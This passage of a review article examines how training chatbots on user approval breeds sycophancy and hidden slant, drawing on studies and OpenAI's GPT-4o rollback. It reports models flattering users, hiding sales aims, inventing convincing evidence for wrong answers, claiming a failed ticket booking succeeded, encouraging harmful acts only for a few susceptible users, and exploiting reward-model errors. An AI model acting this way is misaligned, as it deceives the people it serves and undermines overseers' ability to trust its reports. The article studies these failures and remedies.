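| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 0.66 |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim | 8.1% | 0.76 |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim and tactics | 9.7% | 0.75 |

In this model, training would discourage the chatbot from pushing books openly and encourage it to hide what it was doing, even if nobody instructed it to.

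The comparison is rough. Some people who reported bias in the book experiment would have reported it anyway, and the other experiment counted only people who brought up their suspicions unprompted.

Another assumption in the model is that people like slanted answers better when they don't notice the slant. If unnoticed slant earned 0.72 instead of 0.80, the threshold would drop to about 5%. The assumption is well supported for flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeable advice more highly. It is doubtful for commercial slant, because Sabour and colleagues' participants called the neutral adviser helpful more often than the ones with a hidden aim. Training on approval should therefore encourage flattery but discourage that kind of sales pitch.

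Training can turn a small advantage in approval into a large increase in slanted answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the fourth step, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × difference in score), where β is the strength of the training. The concealed book promotion has an approval of 0.727, against 0.700 for an honest answer. If the score equals approval and the chatbot starts out giving the slanted answer 10% of the time, that share rises to 13% with β at 10, 30% with β at 50 and 62% with β at 100. A company that only monitored approval would need about 4,400 ratings of each kind of answer to detect the 0.027 difference in approval.

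Shapira and colleagues prove that gentle training makes a chatbot agree more with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the result. To see how often agreeing answers score higher, they used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set produced more sycophancy, but on the rest it produced less.

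The small model leaves out other rewards, such as those for accuracy and safety, which developers combine with approval. It also leaves out possible differences between users who give ratings and those who don't, and it treats all users alike, although a chatbot can learn to give different people different answers.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

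OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

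Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

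The user trial was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up. The testers' unease was more informative, even though there were far fewer testers, because nobody had trained the model to please them. User feedback may still have helped reveal the problem after the release. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including feedback, before it concluded that something was wrong, but it does not report which of these led to that conclusion.

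OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release over problems with deception or personality even when user trials look good. It said it would release some updates first to volunteers who would give direct feedback.

In the first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with false beliefs they never discover.

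### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers had warned about this before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

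Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar preference model. Human raters also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they weren't the people who supposedly held the false beliefs.

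During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured.

Later research suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than these results might imply and depends on who is rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, paid workers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment has raters from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

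| The preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The most relevant exception is the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where people rated answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than independent ones, because people who hold a false belief tend to favour the answer that agrees with it. Users of ordinary chatbots also rate answers to their own questions. But the three collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't test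 the conjecture.

Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. After the stage in which models learn to imitate good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

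Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data deserves more of the blame. But the models were small, and many of the answers they imitated came from other companies' models. Those companies had trained their models on preferences, so the imitated answers could have passed on any taste for flattery among human raters.

### When raters cannot check the answer

Training on approval could also produce answers that are wrong but convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people judged answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes per question, and ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups saw work from models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments. For the question-answering task, the researchers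 tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

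Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes for questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

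Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that study's training setup. The original researchers had cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the texts, so it could judge arguments only by whether they sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with the general reward model, and none of the human evaluations. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

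Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer gives its models and raters the information they need. But the faulty setup resembles ordinary user feedback in one respect, because a customer who gives a thumbs-up to advice about the Aster protection plan without having read either policy is also judging an argument by how it sounds.

### Slant for a few susceptible users

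Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to lead to bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

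In another experiment, simulated users asked a therapist-like chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most rated the chatbot well for sensible advice, but a few rated it well for encouraging them. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from information about them and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

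The small model shows why a 20% threshold would not prevent this. Suppose 98% of users always notice slant and 2% never do. Slanted answers for everybody would earn an average of only 0.31, far below the 0.70 for honesty. But slanted answers for the 2% and honest ones for the rest would earn

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.702

Training still favours the slant because the threshold applies separately to each group of users the chatbot can tell apart. A company would need about 820,000 ratings of each version to detect this difference in average approval.

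Williams and colleagues found that the usual remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on user approval.

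The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A conversation with a user, however, gives it a lot of information about that user.

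### Alternatives to user approval

Developers can pay experts to rate answers instead. Experts know more and have no personal interest in hearing that the user is right, but they still need time and the relevant documents to check an answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were experienced readers and programmers, often accepted wrong answers.

A developer can also write down principles and have an AI model score answers against them, but a principle that sounds good can reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate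 agreement and others reduced it.

AI judges can help reduce sycophancy if developers ask them to favor truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues added this request to the Claude 2 preference model's prompt, the model chose less sycophantic answers but still fell well short of a perfect judge. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model without this request picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a judge that always chose a truthful answer when one was available.

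When someone can check the outcome, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators far less often when they were rewarded for being right. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) split the reward into five parts, including factual correctness and resistance to social pressure. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on one test.

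Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily make it less likely to agree with users on matters of opinion. In one of the model families that Yang and colleagues studied, agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points during the final stage of training, which used checkable tasks, more than at any earlier stage. Much everyday advice is only partly checkable. Nobody can check whether Aster is the better plan for everyone, but a developer could reward a chatbot for mentioning every difference in coverage that matters to a particular customer.

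### Current models and current practice

Sycophancy remains common in models from 2026, but it is unclear whether it is declining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This required no further training, so a company that stopped training on user ratings could still make its chatbot more sycophantic by having it remember its users. The study did not compare successive models from the same company, which would be necessary to detect a trend.

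*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses ratings to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the paper, the main reward comes from trained raters, because signals from users remain noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried predicting five kinds of user behaviour, including emoji reactions and written feedback, but kept only the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. It used these only to select examples for the model to imitate.

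Meta also learned to distrust unusually high scores from its reward model. The model rated the twelfth version of the chatbot above the previous one on 70.7% of requests from real users, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. But on conversations from internal testers it rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, and in a live trial one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and they now try to keep such scores below 65%.

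This limit catches a chatbot whose answers score higher with the reward model than with people. It would not catch a chatbot that people rate highly because it flatters them, since Meta's aim for these characters is engagement and its raters rank answers by how engaging they are.
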